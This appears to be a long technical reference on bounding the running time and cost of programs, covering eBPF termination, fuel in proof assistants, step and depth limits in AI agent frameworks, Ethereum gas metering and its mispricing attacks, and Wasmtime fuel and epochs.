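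The watchdog checks at intervals equal to the time limit. A program that starts just after one check will be slightly under the limit at the next, so it can run for almost twice the limit before Rex stops it. The timer can't interrupt some programs at all, because they run while the processor is handling a hardware interrupt.

These safeguards add little overhead. An empty program took about 43 nanoseconds in Rex and 42 in eBPF. Taking and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF, partly because Rex has to record the lock. The data cache that had needed seven eBPF programs handled 1.92 million requests a second in its original form and 1.98 million when rewritten in Rex. Rex doesn't prove that a program will terminate, but it does limit how long the program can run, which is what the kernel needed.

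### Where Linux stands in late 2026

In September 2025, sidchintamaneni (2025) posted a new version of Sahu's patches, again titled *Fast-Path approach for BPF program termination*, with tests on long nested loops. A code check by netdev, the kernel's networking list, shows that the kernel's own watchdog would now trigger the stop. The patches do not seem to have become part of Linux since. *Exploring Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis from June, still treats early stopping as an addition to eBPF. It finds that this approach and Rex make different trade-offs between safety, speed and what programmers can write.

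The million-instruction limit also remains. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, told a developers' meeting that the verifier still goes through ordinary loops one pass at a time, and that modest nested loops can reach the limit. He is working on an analysis to handle such loops as a whole. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, report that the verifier also wastes part of the limit exploring paths that no run could take. They built a quick test that finds these paths, and its central operation is now part of Linux.

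Linux appears to be moving towards more checks while programs run. Alden (2026) reports in *BPF in the agentic era* that, at the same meeting, Starovoitov said the verifier would soon use them where necessary, partly because AI coding agents struggle with its error messages. He said that BPF was the only kind of code where he had seen language models give up. LWN's *Suspending and resuming BPF programs* describes an experiment that would let a program pause and continue later. For now, a program has to run to completion in the context where it started.

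### Interpreters that count operations

Limiting a run is much easier when an interpreter executes the program. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions one by one, so it can keep a count as it goes:

```
before each operation:
  count = count + 1
  if count > limit, stop with an error
```

Starlark, the configuration language of Google's build tool Bazel, looks like Python but has no `while` loops and forbids recursion by default. Its `for` loops always end, but nested ones can run for too long. The version of Starlark written in Go therefore lets an application set a maximum number of steps.

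smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, is for agents that write their actions as Python code. Python offers no guarantee of termination, so the library's built-in interpreter counts operations and stops the code when it exceeds a maximum. It has a separate limit on the number of passes through a `while` loop.

Suppose an interpreter allows ten million operations, and a plan compares every pair of messages in an inbox, using ten operations per pair. With 1,000 messages there are 499,500 pairs, so the plan needs about five million operations and finishes. With 2,000 messages it needs about twenty million, and the interpreter stops it halfway. As with any cap, the reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the plan will finish.

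Unlike a time limit, an operation count doesn't depend on the machine. The same plan with the same data and tool results stops at the same point every time, which makes failures easier to reproduce. With a time limit, a plan might finish on a quiet machine and fail on a busy one.

The weakness of instruction limits is that some operations use far more memory or processor time than others, as in the Bitcoin script that kept doubling a value. In Python, `"a" * 10**10` uses only one multiplication and one power, but it requires a ten-gigabyte string. If the interpreter checks the count only between operations, it can't interrupt an operation that is using up the memory or the processor. Limiting the size of values helps too, and so does giving more demanding operations a higher count, as gas metering does.

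Calls to tools and models cause the same problem, since each might count as one operation no matter how long it takes or how much it costs. Fifty model calls at four cents each would cost two dollars, but could use only 50 of an interpreter's ten million allowed operations.

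## What does a fuel parameter bound?

A fuel parameter is a number that a programmer adds to a recursive function so that its recursion must end. Each call passes on a smaller number than it received, and a call that receives zero stops, even if its work is unfinished. Fuel resembles an interpreter's operation limit, but it usually limits only how deeply the calls nest. A function with a small nesting depth can still make an enormous number of calls, and one published cost bound for AI agents does not account for this.

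### Why proof assistants use fuel

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. In these systems a proof is a kind of program, and a function that never stops could serve as a proof of anything. *An Evaluation Function for Imp*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations, gives a one-line example of a function that takes a number and does nothing but call itself, which would prove a false statement if Rocq accepted it. Rocq therefore accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function always stops.

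Rocq's termination check causes trouble for anyone writing an interpreter for a language with `while` loops. To run `while b do c` when b is true, the interpreter runs c and then runs the same loop again. The loop is no smaller, so Rocq rejects the interpreter with the message "Cannot guess decreasing argument of fix". The rejection is correct, because some programs in the interpreted language run forever.

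Adding fuel solves the problem. This version is close to one by Leroy (2010), in *Mechanized semantics*, where s stands for the current values of the variables:

```
run(0, any command, s)  =  out of fuel
run(n+1, skip, s)       =  s
run(n+1, x := e, s)     =  s with x set to the value of e
run(n+1, c1; c2, s)     =  run(n, c2, s1)
                           where s1 = run(n, c1, s)
run(n+1, while b do c, s)
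    if b is false       =  s
    if b is true        =  run(n, while b do c, s1)
                           where s1 = run(n, c, s)
```

If an inner call runs out of fuel, the whole run does too. *While Loops in Coq* (2023) explains that Rocq accepts the function because it can check that the fuel decreases at each recursive call.

Suppose X is 3 and the program is `while X > 0 do X := X - 1`. The interpreter calls itself on the loop when X is 3, 2, 1 and 0, with one less unit of fuel each time. The last call on the loop needs at least one unit, so the minimum for the whole run is four units. The interpreter also makes three calls to run the loop's body, for a total of seven calls on four units of fuel.

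The textbook's first version returned an empty set of variables when the fuel ran out. Nobody could tell from that result whether the program had finished, so the next version returned a separate value to mark the failure.

Leroy and Software Foundations both prove that more fuel never changes a finished answer. If run(n, c, s) finishes with some result and m is at least n, then run(m, c, s) finishes with the same result. The proof is by induction on n. A call that finishes with n units relies only on inner calls that finish with n − 1, and these give the same results with m − 1. So two finished runs of the same program always agree, even if they started with different amounts of fuel, because both must agree with a run that has the two amounts combined. If a run ends with "out of fuel", one more unit might have been enough, or the program might never stop.

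Fuel works well in real proof software. *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a checker for Lean proofs, written in Lean. No one can prove that it always stops, because some inputs are known to make Lean's checking rules loop forever. The checker therefore allows 1,000 nested calls to its main functions and reports an error beyond that. This limit is enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, even though doing so takes far more than 1,000 calls in total.

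### Depth and total work

Software Foundations points out that fuel does not count the interpreter's steps. The rule for `c1; c2` gives both inner calls the same amount of fuel, however much `c1` uses.

Consider a function that splits its task in two and calls itself on each part, until the parts are small enough to finish directly. Let T(n) be the most calls it can make with n units of fuel, leaving out any call that receives zero. Then

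T(0) = 0 and T(n) = 1 + 2 × T(n − 1).

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2 × (T(n − 1) + 1). T(n) + 1 starts at 1 and doubles with each unit of fuel, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty units allow 1,048,575 calls.

Loops can also do a lot of work at a modest depth. The plan that looks for groups of three related messages in an inbox of 1,000 runs its innermost block a billion times. In the interpreter above, it would need only a little over 3,000 units of fuel, because each of its three nested loops adds about 1,000 to the depth.

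Descriptions of fuel often don't distinguish the depth of nested calls from their total number. *From F to DOT* (2015), which helped to popularise the technique, describes fuel as a limit on the "amount of work" an interpreter may do, but this limit can grow exponentially with the fuel. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (2026) follows the same design. To apply a function, its interpreter passes equal fuel to three inner calls, which evaluate the function, its argument and its body. Twenty units of fuel therefore limit it to (3²⁰ − 1)/2 calls, or about 1.7 billion.

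A proof that the fuel is sufficient doesn't bound the running time. *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics* (2024) uses fuel to describe how JavaScript matches text against a search pattern. Unlike most such work, it gives a formula, based on the sizes of the pattern and the text, for an amount of fuel that always suffices. This amount can be calculated before the run, but it limits how deeply calls nest, not how long they take. For example, the pattern `(a+)+b` looks for one or more groups of a's followed by a b. Thirty a's can be divided into groups in more than 500 million ways, and if no b follows them, a matcher that applies JavaScript's rules literally will try every one before it reports failure.

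### Fuel that calls share

In the interpreter above, each inner call gets its own copy of the fuel. Kumar and Myreen (2018), in *Clocked Definitions in HOL*, compare this with a design in which the calls share it. Each command returns the fuel it has left along with its result, and the next command starts with that amount:

```
run(n, c1; c2, s)  =  run(n1, c2, s1)
                      where (s1, n1) = run(n, c1, s)
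```

If c1 starts with 100 units and uses 70, c2 gets 30. Programmers call this threading the fuel through the calls. Kumar and Myreen explain that copied fuel limits the depth of a computation, while shared fuel limits its length. The table shows the difference for a function that calls itself twice, if each call costs one unit:

| Fuel | Most calls with copied fuel | Most calls with shared fuel |
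|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 30 |

Sharing makes it harder to prove that the interpreter stops. The proof depends on c1 never returning more fuel than it received, which is cumbersome to prove before the proof assistant has accepted the interpreter's definition. Kumar and Myreen avoid this problem with a small wrapper that compares the two amounts and keeps the smaller. Once the proof assistant has accepted the definition, they prove that the fuel never rises and remove the wrapper.

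Their interpreter uses one unit of fuel for each pass of a `while` loop and none for other steps, since every other recursive call works on a smaller piece of the program. The fuel therefore limits the total number of passes through all loops. Counted this way, the plan with three nested loops would need 1,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 units, or just over a billion, instead of 3,000. A reviewer who saw that figure would be much more likely to question the plan.

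Shared fuel serves the same purpose as an interpreter's operation count. Some systems that run WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, also call a running count "fuel", which is the same technique as gas metering.

### Any starting amount will do

A termination checker confirms that the fuel falls, but it doesn't check how much there is at the start. A function that starts with 10¹⁰⁰ units passes as easily as one that starts with ten. At a billion units a second, 10¹⁰⁰ units would last 10⁹¹ seconds, far longer than the universe has existed. Sharing the fuel between calls wouldn't prevent such a long run.

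Large amounts of fuel are common in practice. In *Functional Big-step Semantics*, Owens, Myreen and colleagues use shared fuel and suggest starting with a very large number when running test programs. CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof of correctness, allows some of its searches up to 10¹² iterations, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022). A search that used all 10¹² would take about 17 minutes at a nanosecond per iteration, or more than 11 days at a microsecond per iteration.

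A variant called CompCert-SSA leaves the fuel undefined in its source code instead of choosing a number, and the finished compiler defines it as one more than itself. Taking one unit away leaves the same amount, so the fuel never runs out. Rocq still accepts the functions that use it, because in the source code the fuel looks like any other whole number. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, describes this use of "infinite fuel" and points out that it assumes termination without proving it.

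The CompCert paper defends these choices much as matklad does, arguing that the user can't tell a function that never stops from one that takes far too long. That is reasonable for a compiler, since its user can interrupt it. But someone approving an agent plan in advance needs to know how much fuel the plan starts with and whether its calls share that fuel.

### A cost bound for an agent loop

Liu (2026) gives a cost bound for an agent with a step limit, using *λ_A*, a formal language for composing agents. Liu writes an agent's main loop as fixₙ e, where n is the maximum number of steps and e is the loop's body. The body receives an input x and a function s that continues the loop. Each call to s runs the body again with n lowered by one, so n acts as fuel.

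When n reaches zero, the loop returns its current input as if it were the answer. As with the textbook's first interpreter, the result doesn't show whether the agent finished or ran out of steps.

The cost theorem limits the total cost of an agent with n steps to n times the price of its most expensive model or tool call. With 20 steps and a price of one cent per call, the limit is $0.20. The proof assumes that each step makes at most one such call and that the body uses s at most once.

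The language doesn't enforce the assumption about s. Its typing rule requires only that e take a function of some type τ → τ and return another function of that type. The following body meets this requirement, with `model` standing for a call to a language model:

```
λs. λx. s (s (model x))
```

It sends x to the model, continues the loop from the reply, and then continues it again from the result. The number of model calls is therefore 0 when n is 0, and otherwise one more than twice the number for n − 1. That is the recurrence for copied fuel, so the total is 2ⁿ − 1. With two steps the agent makes three calls, one more than the theorem allows. With twenty steps:

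- The agent makes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 calls.
- At $0.01 each, they cost $10,485.75.

This calculation is this reference's own, not Liu's. The cost is more than 52,000 times the theorem's limit of $0.20. Liu is right that the loop stops, since n falls whenever the body continues it, but the cost limit doesn't hold for every program the language accepts. The paper lists loop termination among the results checked in Coq, but not the cost bound.

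The assumption holds for the most common kind of agent. In each step, the model chooses a tool, the tool runs, and the agent either continues once with the result or finishes. The language could enforce this with a rule that lets each path through the body use s at most once, like LFPL's rule for variables that contain tokens.

But some useful agents do call themselves twice, such as the plan that summarises a document by repeatedly halving it. For 64 pages, its calls nest only seven deep, but it makes 127 model calls. A limit of seven steps would let it finish, and the theorem would then wrongly give a maximum of seven calls.

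Liu also compared the predicted maximum with the actual number of calls for five agents:

| Agent | Step limit | Predicted maximum calls | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Factorial of 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research agent | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Self-learning agent | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Refinement loop | 5 | 10 | 3 |

For the last three agents, the predictions allow two calls per step, one to the model and one to a tool, although the theorem allows only one. This is presumably why the paper gives a maximum of $0.40 after the table and $0.20 after the theorem. If a tool call costs as much as a model call, $0.40 is the right maximum for a 20-step agent of this kind.

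None of the five agents made more calls than its step limit, so the results also fit the theorem's stricter limit. But none of them appears to split its task and continue twice, which is the case where the theorem fails.

### Agents that start other agents

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system in which agents act by writing programs in Haskell. A type checker rejects any program that breaks the developer's policy, such as a rule about which files the agent may use. The programs can start subagents, which write programs of their own.

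In the formal model, every agent has a depth limit. If an agent's limit is n, the subagents in its program can have a limit of at most n − 1, and an agent with a limit of zero returns nothing. The limit usually comes from a configuration file.

However, the model doesn't limit how many subagents each program starts. One of the paper's examples is a task with a separate subagent for each customer. Suppose that each of these starts another subagent for each of the customer's messages. A depth limit of 3 is enough for this, however many customers there are:

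| Customers | Messages per customer | Model calls | Cost at $0.01 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,051 | $10.51 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 105,001 | $1,050.01 |

These totals are for the case where every program passes the type checker on the first attempt. In the paper's tests, agents needed an average of 0.1 retries per call and never more than three.

The λ_A body that continues its loop twice can make a very large number of calls, but that number depends only on n. Here the number depends on the data, so the depth limit alone doesn't cap it. Haskell also isn't a total language, so a program could keep starting subagents one after another forever without going more than one level deeper.

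Zhou and colleagues use the depth limit to prove that any policy the type checker enforces on ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agents. They don't claim that the limit controls cost. They mention resource limits as a possible extension, and they include amortized analysis among the methods they suggest for building on their system.

### What the limits in agent frameworks count

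Popular tools for building agents have similar limits, and their names can be misleading. LangGraph, a framework that arranges an agent's steps in a graph, has a setting called `recursion_limit`. LangChain's *recursion_limit* describes it as the maximum number of times a call can recurse, with a default of 25. But according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, that error appears when the graph has used up its maximum number of steps.

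A reply in nirgi's forum thread, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, explains more exactly, based on the source code, that the setting limits supersteps. A superstep is one round of the graph, in which several parts can run at the same time. If each round makes 100 model calls in parallel, a limit of 25 allows 2,500 calls.

An agent that reaches the limit stops with an error, and as far as nirgi could tell, its partial answer is lost. For complex graphs that reach the limit naturally, LangChain suggests raising it, and gives 1,000 as an example. That makes sense for a setting meant to catch endless loops, but a limit of 1,000 allows forty times as many rounds as a limit of 25.

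Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, limits depth. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the default for `agents.max_depth` as 1, which lets the main agent start subagents but prevents them from starting others. It warns that raising the value can lead to agents starting more agents at each level, and so to higher token use. Another setting, `agents.max_threads`, limits how many agents are open at once, with a default of six. It doesn't limit the total, since new agents can start as earlier ones finish. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex also offers a token budget that the main agent and its subagents share, which works like shared fuel.

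Even a depth of 1 can allow a lot of work. *Infinite recursion protection*, from the manual for Bubble, a tool for building web applications, describes a workflow that schedules 1,000 others. All 1,000 run under the default depth limit of 10, because each is only one level below the workflow that scheduled it.

A depth limit can become part of a cost bound if the system also limits how many subagents each agent may start. With at most b subagents per agent and d levels below the main agent, the total number of agents is at most

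1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ.

If b is 5, a depth of 1 allows 6 agents and a depth of 3 allows 156. Each agent also needs a limit on its own model calls. If that limit is 20 and each call costs at most one cent, the 156 agents can make at most 3,120 calls, costing at most $31.20.

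## How does gas metering cap a cost that nobody predicted?

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independently owned computers. Anyone can publish a program on it, called a smart contract, and anyone can run that program by sending a transaction. Each computer that checks the record then runs the same program. Nobody has to review these programs first, and some could loop forever, so Ethereum charges for every operation as it happens, in a unit called gas, and stops the program when its prepaid allowance runs out. This works on any program, but it protects the computers only if the prices are right, and Ethereum has had to correct them several times.

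### One transaction, step by step

The sender of a transaction chooses two numbers. The gas limit is the most gas that the run may use. The maximum fee is the most that the sender will pay for each unit of gas, in gwei, which are billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. The network then does the following:

1. It checks that the sender can pay for the whole gas limit.
2. It charges 21,000 gas for the transaction itself.
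3. Before each operation, it compares the operation's price with the gas that remains. If there is enough, it subtracts the price and carries out the operation.
4. If there isn't enough, it stops the program, reverses all the program's changes and keeps the fee for the entire limit.
5. If the program finishes, the sender doesn't pay for the unused gas.

*Gas and fees*, a guide on Ethereum's official website, gives an example in which seven operations store the number 42. The sender sets a limit of 50,000 gas. The stack in the table is a short list of working values.

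| Step | Charge | Gas left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50,000 |
| Charge for the transaction | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| Put two numbers on the stack | 3 + 3 | 28,994 |
| Write 42 to temporary memory | 6 | 28,988 |
| Put two more numbers on the stack | 3 + 3 | 28,982 |
| Write 42 to permanent storage | 22,100 | 6,882 |
| Stop | 0 | 6,882 |

The permanent write costs more than everything else together, because computers across the network have to keep the number from then on.

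The run uses 43,118 gas. At 12 gwei a unit, the fee is 517,416 gwei, a little under a dollar at November 2026 prices. If 12 gwei is also the sender's maximum fee per unit, the sender knows before the run, without anyone analysing the program, that the fee can't exceed 50,000 × 12 = 600,000 gwei.

If the limit were 40,000, the program would reach the permanent write with 18,982 gas left, which is too little. The network would stop it there and charge for all 40,000 units. The failed run would cost 480,000 gwei, about 93% of the price of the successful one, and wouldn't store the number 42. A limit of 20,000 wouldn't cover the first charge, so the network would reject the transaction without charging anything.

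The maximum fee matters because the price of a unit of gas changes with demand. The network handles transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. If a block is more than half full, the minimum price for the next one rises by up to 12.5%. In the guide's example, a run of full blocks raises the minimum from 0.1 gwei to more than 10,000 gwei by the hundredth block, about 20 minutes later. A transaction whose maximum fee is below the minimum price has to wait, but it never costs more than the sender agreed to.

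### Why nobody needs a termination proof

Every operation uses some of the remaining gas, except a few free ones that end the run, so any program's run must end. Under the current gas schedule, a loop that only jumps back to its own start uses 12 gas per pass. With a limit of 50,000 gas, of which 21,000 goes to the base charge for a transaction, the loop ends after about 2,400 passes.

Gas metering works like the shared fuel in the previous section, except that different operations use different amounts of gas. When one contract calls another, the second draws on the same supply, so nested calls can't multiply the total. Because the gas is limited, the network doesn't have to solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable, and the language can be Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation, including ones that never end.

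Prices can also depend on how much data an operation handles. According to Albert, Gordillo and colleagues (2018), in *Running on Fumes*, a program that uses temporary memory up to slot a, where each slot holds 32 bytes, pays in total

3a + a²/512, with the second part rounded down.

A thousand slots cost 4,953 gas. A hundred thousand slots, or 3.2 megabytes, would cost about 19.8 million, which is more than Ethereum now allows for one transaction. A program that keeps doubling a value, like the Bitcoin script in an earlier section, would soon run out of gas.

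Reversing the changes also prevents work from being left half-finished, as it can be under most caps. If a contract cancelled a booking and ran out of gas before issuing the refund, the booking would be restored. Ethereum can do this because a contract changes only Ethereum's own records, whereas an agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

### When the prices are wrong

The gas limit caps how much gas a program can use, but running the program also uses time and memory on the network's computers. If an operation is charged too little gas, a program can stay within its limit and still take those computers a long time to run.

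*Broken Metre*, by Perez and Livshits, describes two attacks in 2016 that exploited underpriced operations. In September, somebody flooded the network with transactions that looked up the size of other contracts' code. Each lookup cost only 20 gas, so about 1,500 of them cost less than a cent, but each one made the computer search its disk. When Perez and Livshits later ran these transactions on their own machine, each took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. During the attack, the network produced blocks at less than half its usual rate.

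The next attack used the operation that deletes a contract and sends its remaining money to another address. This operation cost no gas, and if the address was new, the network created an account for it. The attackers cheaply created so many accounts that computers on the network began to run short of memory. Ethereum's developers then raised the price of a code-size lookup from 20 to 700 gas and the price of deletion from 0 to 5,000, and added a charge for any account a deletion created.

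Perez and Livshits wanted to know how many other prices were wrong. They replayed two and a half months of transactions from 2018 and timed each operation. Even simple arithmetic didn't match its prices:

| Operation | Gas | Average time (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 82 |
| Multiplication | 5 | 97 |
| Division | 5 | 476 |
| Power | about 51 | 288 |

Division cost as much gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. Raising a number to a power cost ten times as much gas as division but took 40% less time.

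Operations that read stored data were even harder to price because their speed depended on whether the data was already in memory. Large test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when it was, so no fixed price could suit both cases.

They then searched for the slowest programs that a given amount of gas could buy, using a genetic algorithm, a method that improves candidates over many generations:

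1. The algorithm generated random programs of about 4,000 operations, favouring operations that were slow for their price.
2. It ran each program and divided the gas used by the time taken.
3. It made new programs by joining the start of one to the end of another and by replacing single operations.
4. It repeated the second and third steps, looking for programs that used less and less gas per second.

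An average transaction on the test machine used about 20 million gas a second. The first generation of programs used 1.25 million a second, and generation 243 used only 107,000. By then, programs using 9.9 million gas, about one full block, took 93 seconds to run, long enough for the network to produce seven more blocks. Perez and Livshits report an average slowdown of more than 100 times. They estimated that, for about 74 cents a block, an attacker could stop ordinary computers from keeping up.

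They also ran 10 million gas of these programs on the main software packages, called clients, that computers use to take part in Ethereum:

| Client | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Aleth | 93.6 |
| Geth | 75.6 |
| Parity | 47.1 |
| Parity on a faster machine | 18.2 |
| Geth after a fix | 3.3 |

Perez and Livshits reported the problem in October 2019 and received a $5,000 reward. The fix made the Geth client faster at finding stored data without changing gas prices. The same 10 million gas could therefore take 3 seconds or more than 90 seconds, depending on the software and the machine. Converting a gas limit into a time limit requires knowing both.

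### Higher limits and new prices

These prices matter more as Ethereum puts more work into each block. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) reports that the block gas limit doubled during 2025. The official guide now uses 60 million gas in its examples. At first, a single transaction could use all the gas in a block. Ethereum now rejects any transaction with a limit above 16,777,216 gas, a cap that *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed to make attacks harder and checking times more predictable. One transaction can therefore use at most 28% of a block with a limit of 60 million gas.

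*Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, found that the cap would mainly affect a small number of sophisticated users. Splitting their large transactions to stay under it would have cost each of them at most 0.27 ether over that period.

The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, changes the gas costs of operations. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) lists the proposals, which aim to make gas costs consistent so that single bottlenecks limit the network less. *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) describes two of the main changes. EIP-8037 raises the gas cost of creating stored data and meters it separately, and EIP-8038 raises the gas cost of using data already stored. Ethereum last adjusted these costs in 2021, and the stored data has grown a great deal since. The new costs should allow about three times as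 much work. The Geth developers had said they couldn't support a higher gas limit unless the mispriced operations were fixed.

Gas prices can become too high as well as too low. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) lists a proposal on computation prices as no longer needed, because faster clients had brought the real cost of every operation below its current price.

A deeper problem is that one unit has to cover several resources. Heimbach and Babel found that writing to storage used 34.9% of the gas spent on running programs on Ethereum. On Base, a related network that runs the same kind of program, reading from storage and computing were more important, at 29.2% and 24.3%. They argue for metering resources separately, and EIP-8037 does this in part by adding a separate meter. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, recommends treating gas prices as measurements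 to keep updating, and ten years of corrections support this advice.

However, new prices can break old programs. The Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions under the new prices, and the large majority ran exactly as before. Some ran out of gas but would finish with a higher limit. A few failed even with a much higher limit, typically because their code specified a fixed amount of gas. For example, a common way of sending money gives the receiving contract exactly 2,300 gas, and nobody can raise that from outside. CoinLab's *Glamsterdam could affect up to 15,000 Ethereum contracts* (2026) reports one developer's upper estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 affected contracts. A gas limit that was high enough when someone approved it can therefore become too low, even if the program and its data stay the same.

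The upgrade isn't on the main network yet. In October, developers postponed its launch on Hoodi, a public test network, to investigate EIP-8037 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*). The postponement also delayed a test of blocks with 200 million gas. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026), the Hoodi launch is now set for December 15, the design of EIP-8037 is unchanged, and the main network launch has no date.

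### A limit that is too low

Even with perfect prices, somebody has to choose the gas limit. Albert and colleagues describe a lottery contract, EthereumPot, where a bad choice could have left the prize stuck. After players had bought their tickets, an outside service sent the contract a random number, which started a function that found the winner and paid out. The service always called this function with a limit of 400,000 gas. The function went through lists that grew with each player, so with n players it needed up to about

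229,380 + 10,893 × n gas,

leaving out memory and some small charges for the length of the service's message. For 15 players this is 392,775, which is within the limit. For 16 it is 403,668, so the function could run out of gas before paying anyone. Trying again wouldn't help, because nobody could change the limit.

The formula comes from GASTAP, a tool that Albert and colleagues built to find such bounds before a contract runs. It applies the kind of static cost analysis described earlier, but takes its prices from Ethereum's list. They ran it on 258,541 functions from real contracts. The table shows the results for all gas except the charge for memory:

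| Result | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | 86.37% |
| A formula that depends on the data | 5.48% |
| No answer within a minute | 5.08% |
| Proof that the cost is finite, but no formula | 2.74% |
| Other failures | 0.33% |

The tool found a usable bound for 91.85% of the functions, in under five seconds per function on average. The percentage excludes 2,059 of the 10,796 collected files, because the tool couldn't translate them into a form it could analyse. The share of bounds that are fixed numbers is high partly because Ethereum's safety advice discourages programmers from writing functions whose cost depends on stored data.

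In a later version, Albert, Correas and colleagues (2021), in *Don’t Run on Fumes*, found bounds for 90.24% of 318,093 functions. They also show how misleading a contract's source code can be. One function replaces an old list with a new one, and its code contains a single visible loop, which copies the new items. The tool's bound is

5,768 + 3 × new + 5,057 × old + 40,451 × new,

where "new" and "old" are the lengths of the two lists. The compiler adds two loops of its own, and one of them clears the old list item by item. Replacing 1,000 old items with 10 new ones could take about 5.5 million gas, and more than 90% of that would go on clearing the old list. A reviewer who read only the source code would probably expect the cost to depend on the 10 new items.

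A sender who sets the gas limit at or above a proven bound knows that the program won't run out of gas, as long as the prices and data sizes stay the same. The limit also caps the cost when the analysis can't find a bound. For example, the lottery's function for buying tickets contains a loop that subtracts the minimum bet from the player's payment until too little is left. GASTAP couldn't rule out a minimum bet of zero from the code it had. With a minimum bet of zero, the subtraction would never end the loop, but Ethereum would stop it when the gas ran out.

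Senders more often rely on a trial run. Their software runs the transaction on the current data without recording the result, counts the gas and adds a margin, commonly 10% to 25%. But the data can change before the real run. If the lottery function used exactly as much gas as the formula allows, a trial with 10 players would use 338,310 gas. A limit 25% higher would cover at most 17 players.

### Fuel and clocks in WebAssembly

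A system can meter programs this way without a blockchain. Wasmtime runs programs in WebAssembly, or Wasm, the portable format mentioned earlier, inside another application called the host. The host might be a web server running its customers' code or a system running plans for an agent. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two ways the host can stop a program that runs too long.

The first is called fuel. The host gives the program an amount of fuel, the program uses it up as it executes instructions, and Wasmtime interrupts the program when it runs out. In the documentation's example, the host gives a function 10,000 units to calculate a Fibonacci number, then refills the fuel for each subsequent number until one calculation needs more than 10,000. A program with the same fuel and inputs always stops at the same instruction, unless something else makes it behave differently.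 But tracking fuel slows the program down.

The second method limits running time. The host keeps a counter, called the epoch, and raises it at intervals, for example once a second. The program checks the counter as it runs and stops when the epoch reaches the program's deadline. This slows the program by around 10%, which is less than fuel does. But, as with any time limit, the same program with the same inputs might stop at different instructions on different runs, or finish on some of them.

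With either method, the host can end the program or pause it. A paused program can continue later, so a reviewer could look at a plan that has used up its allowance and decide whether to give it more.

A host that only needs to keep its machine responsive should probably use epochs, since they add less overhead and measure time directly. A reviewer who has to reproduce a run needs fuel because, like an interpreter's operation count, it doesn't depend on the machine's speed. Ethereum couldn't use a clock either, since all its computers have to agree on whether a transaction ran out of gas.

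Fuel alone doesn't make a run reproducible. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* lists other sources of variation that the host has to remove. For example, a program that reads the time can behave differently on each run, and a request for more memory can succeed on one machine and fail on another. Some invalid calculations, such as zero divided by zero, can produce different bit patterns.

Metering also has to cover calls to the host. A Wasm program can't send an email or read a file by itself, so it calls functions that the host provides. Fuel, like the Linux verifier's count, leaves out the work those functions do. Epochs don't solve this, because the program checks the counter only in its own code, which doesn't run while it waits for the host. On Ethereum, a contract can act only through operations in the gas schedule, so everything it does is metered. In Wasmtime, whoever writes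 the host functions has to make them deduct fuel.

Suppose a plan's own instructions use ten units of fuel for each email it sends. With 10,000 units it can send 1,000 emails, regardless of how many resources the host uses to send each one. The host can lower this limit because it can read and change the remaining fuel. If its email function subtracts 990 units before sending, and sends nothing when fewer than 990 are left, each email uses 1,000 units in total and the plan can send at most ten.

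## What changes when a step is a call to a model or a tool?

A host can deduct the same 990 units for every email because each one takes about the same resources to send, but a fixed charge doesn't suit a call to a language model. The line `summarise(document)` might use a few hundred tokens on a short note and several hundred thousand on a long report, and nobody knows the exact price until the model finishes writing. The same line might also start subagents that make their own calls, or fail and run again.

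Even the number of calls is a poor guide to the cost. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, where each problem used the answer to the one before. When the model received a whole chain in one call, it read 1,311 tokens and got 65 of the 70 final answers right. When it received one problem per call, with another call to check each answer, it read 3,217 tokens per chain and got all 70 right. The second method took at least 16 times as many calls, but the model read only about 2.5 times as many tokens.

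### What one call costs

A model call uses input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Many models also write reasoning tokens, a hidden working-out that comes before the answer and that the customer pays for. If providers charge for reasoning at the output price, then

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × (visible output + reasoning) + tool fees.

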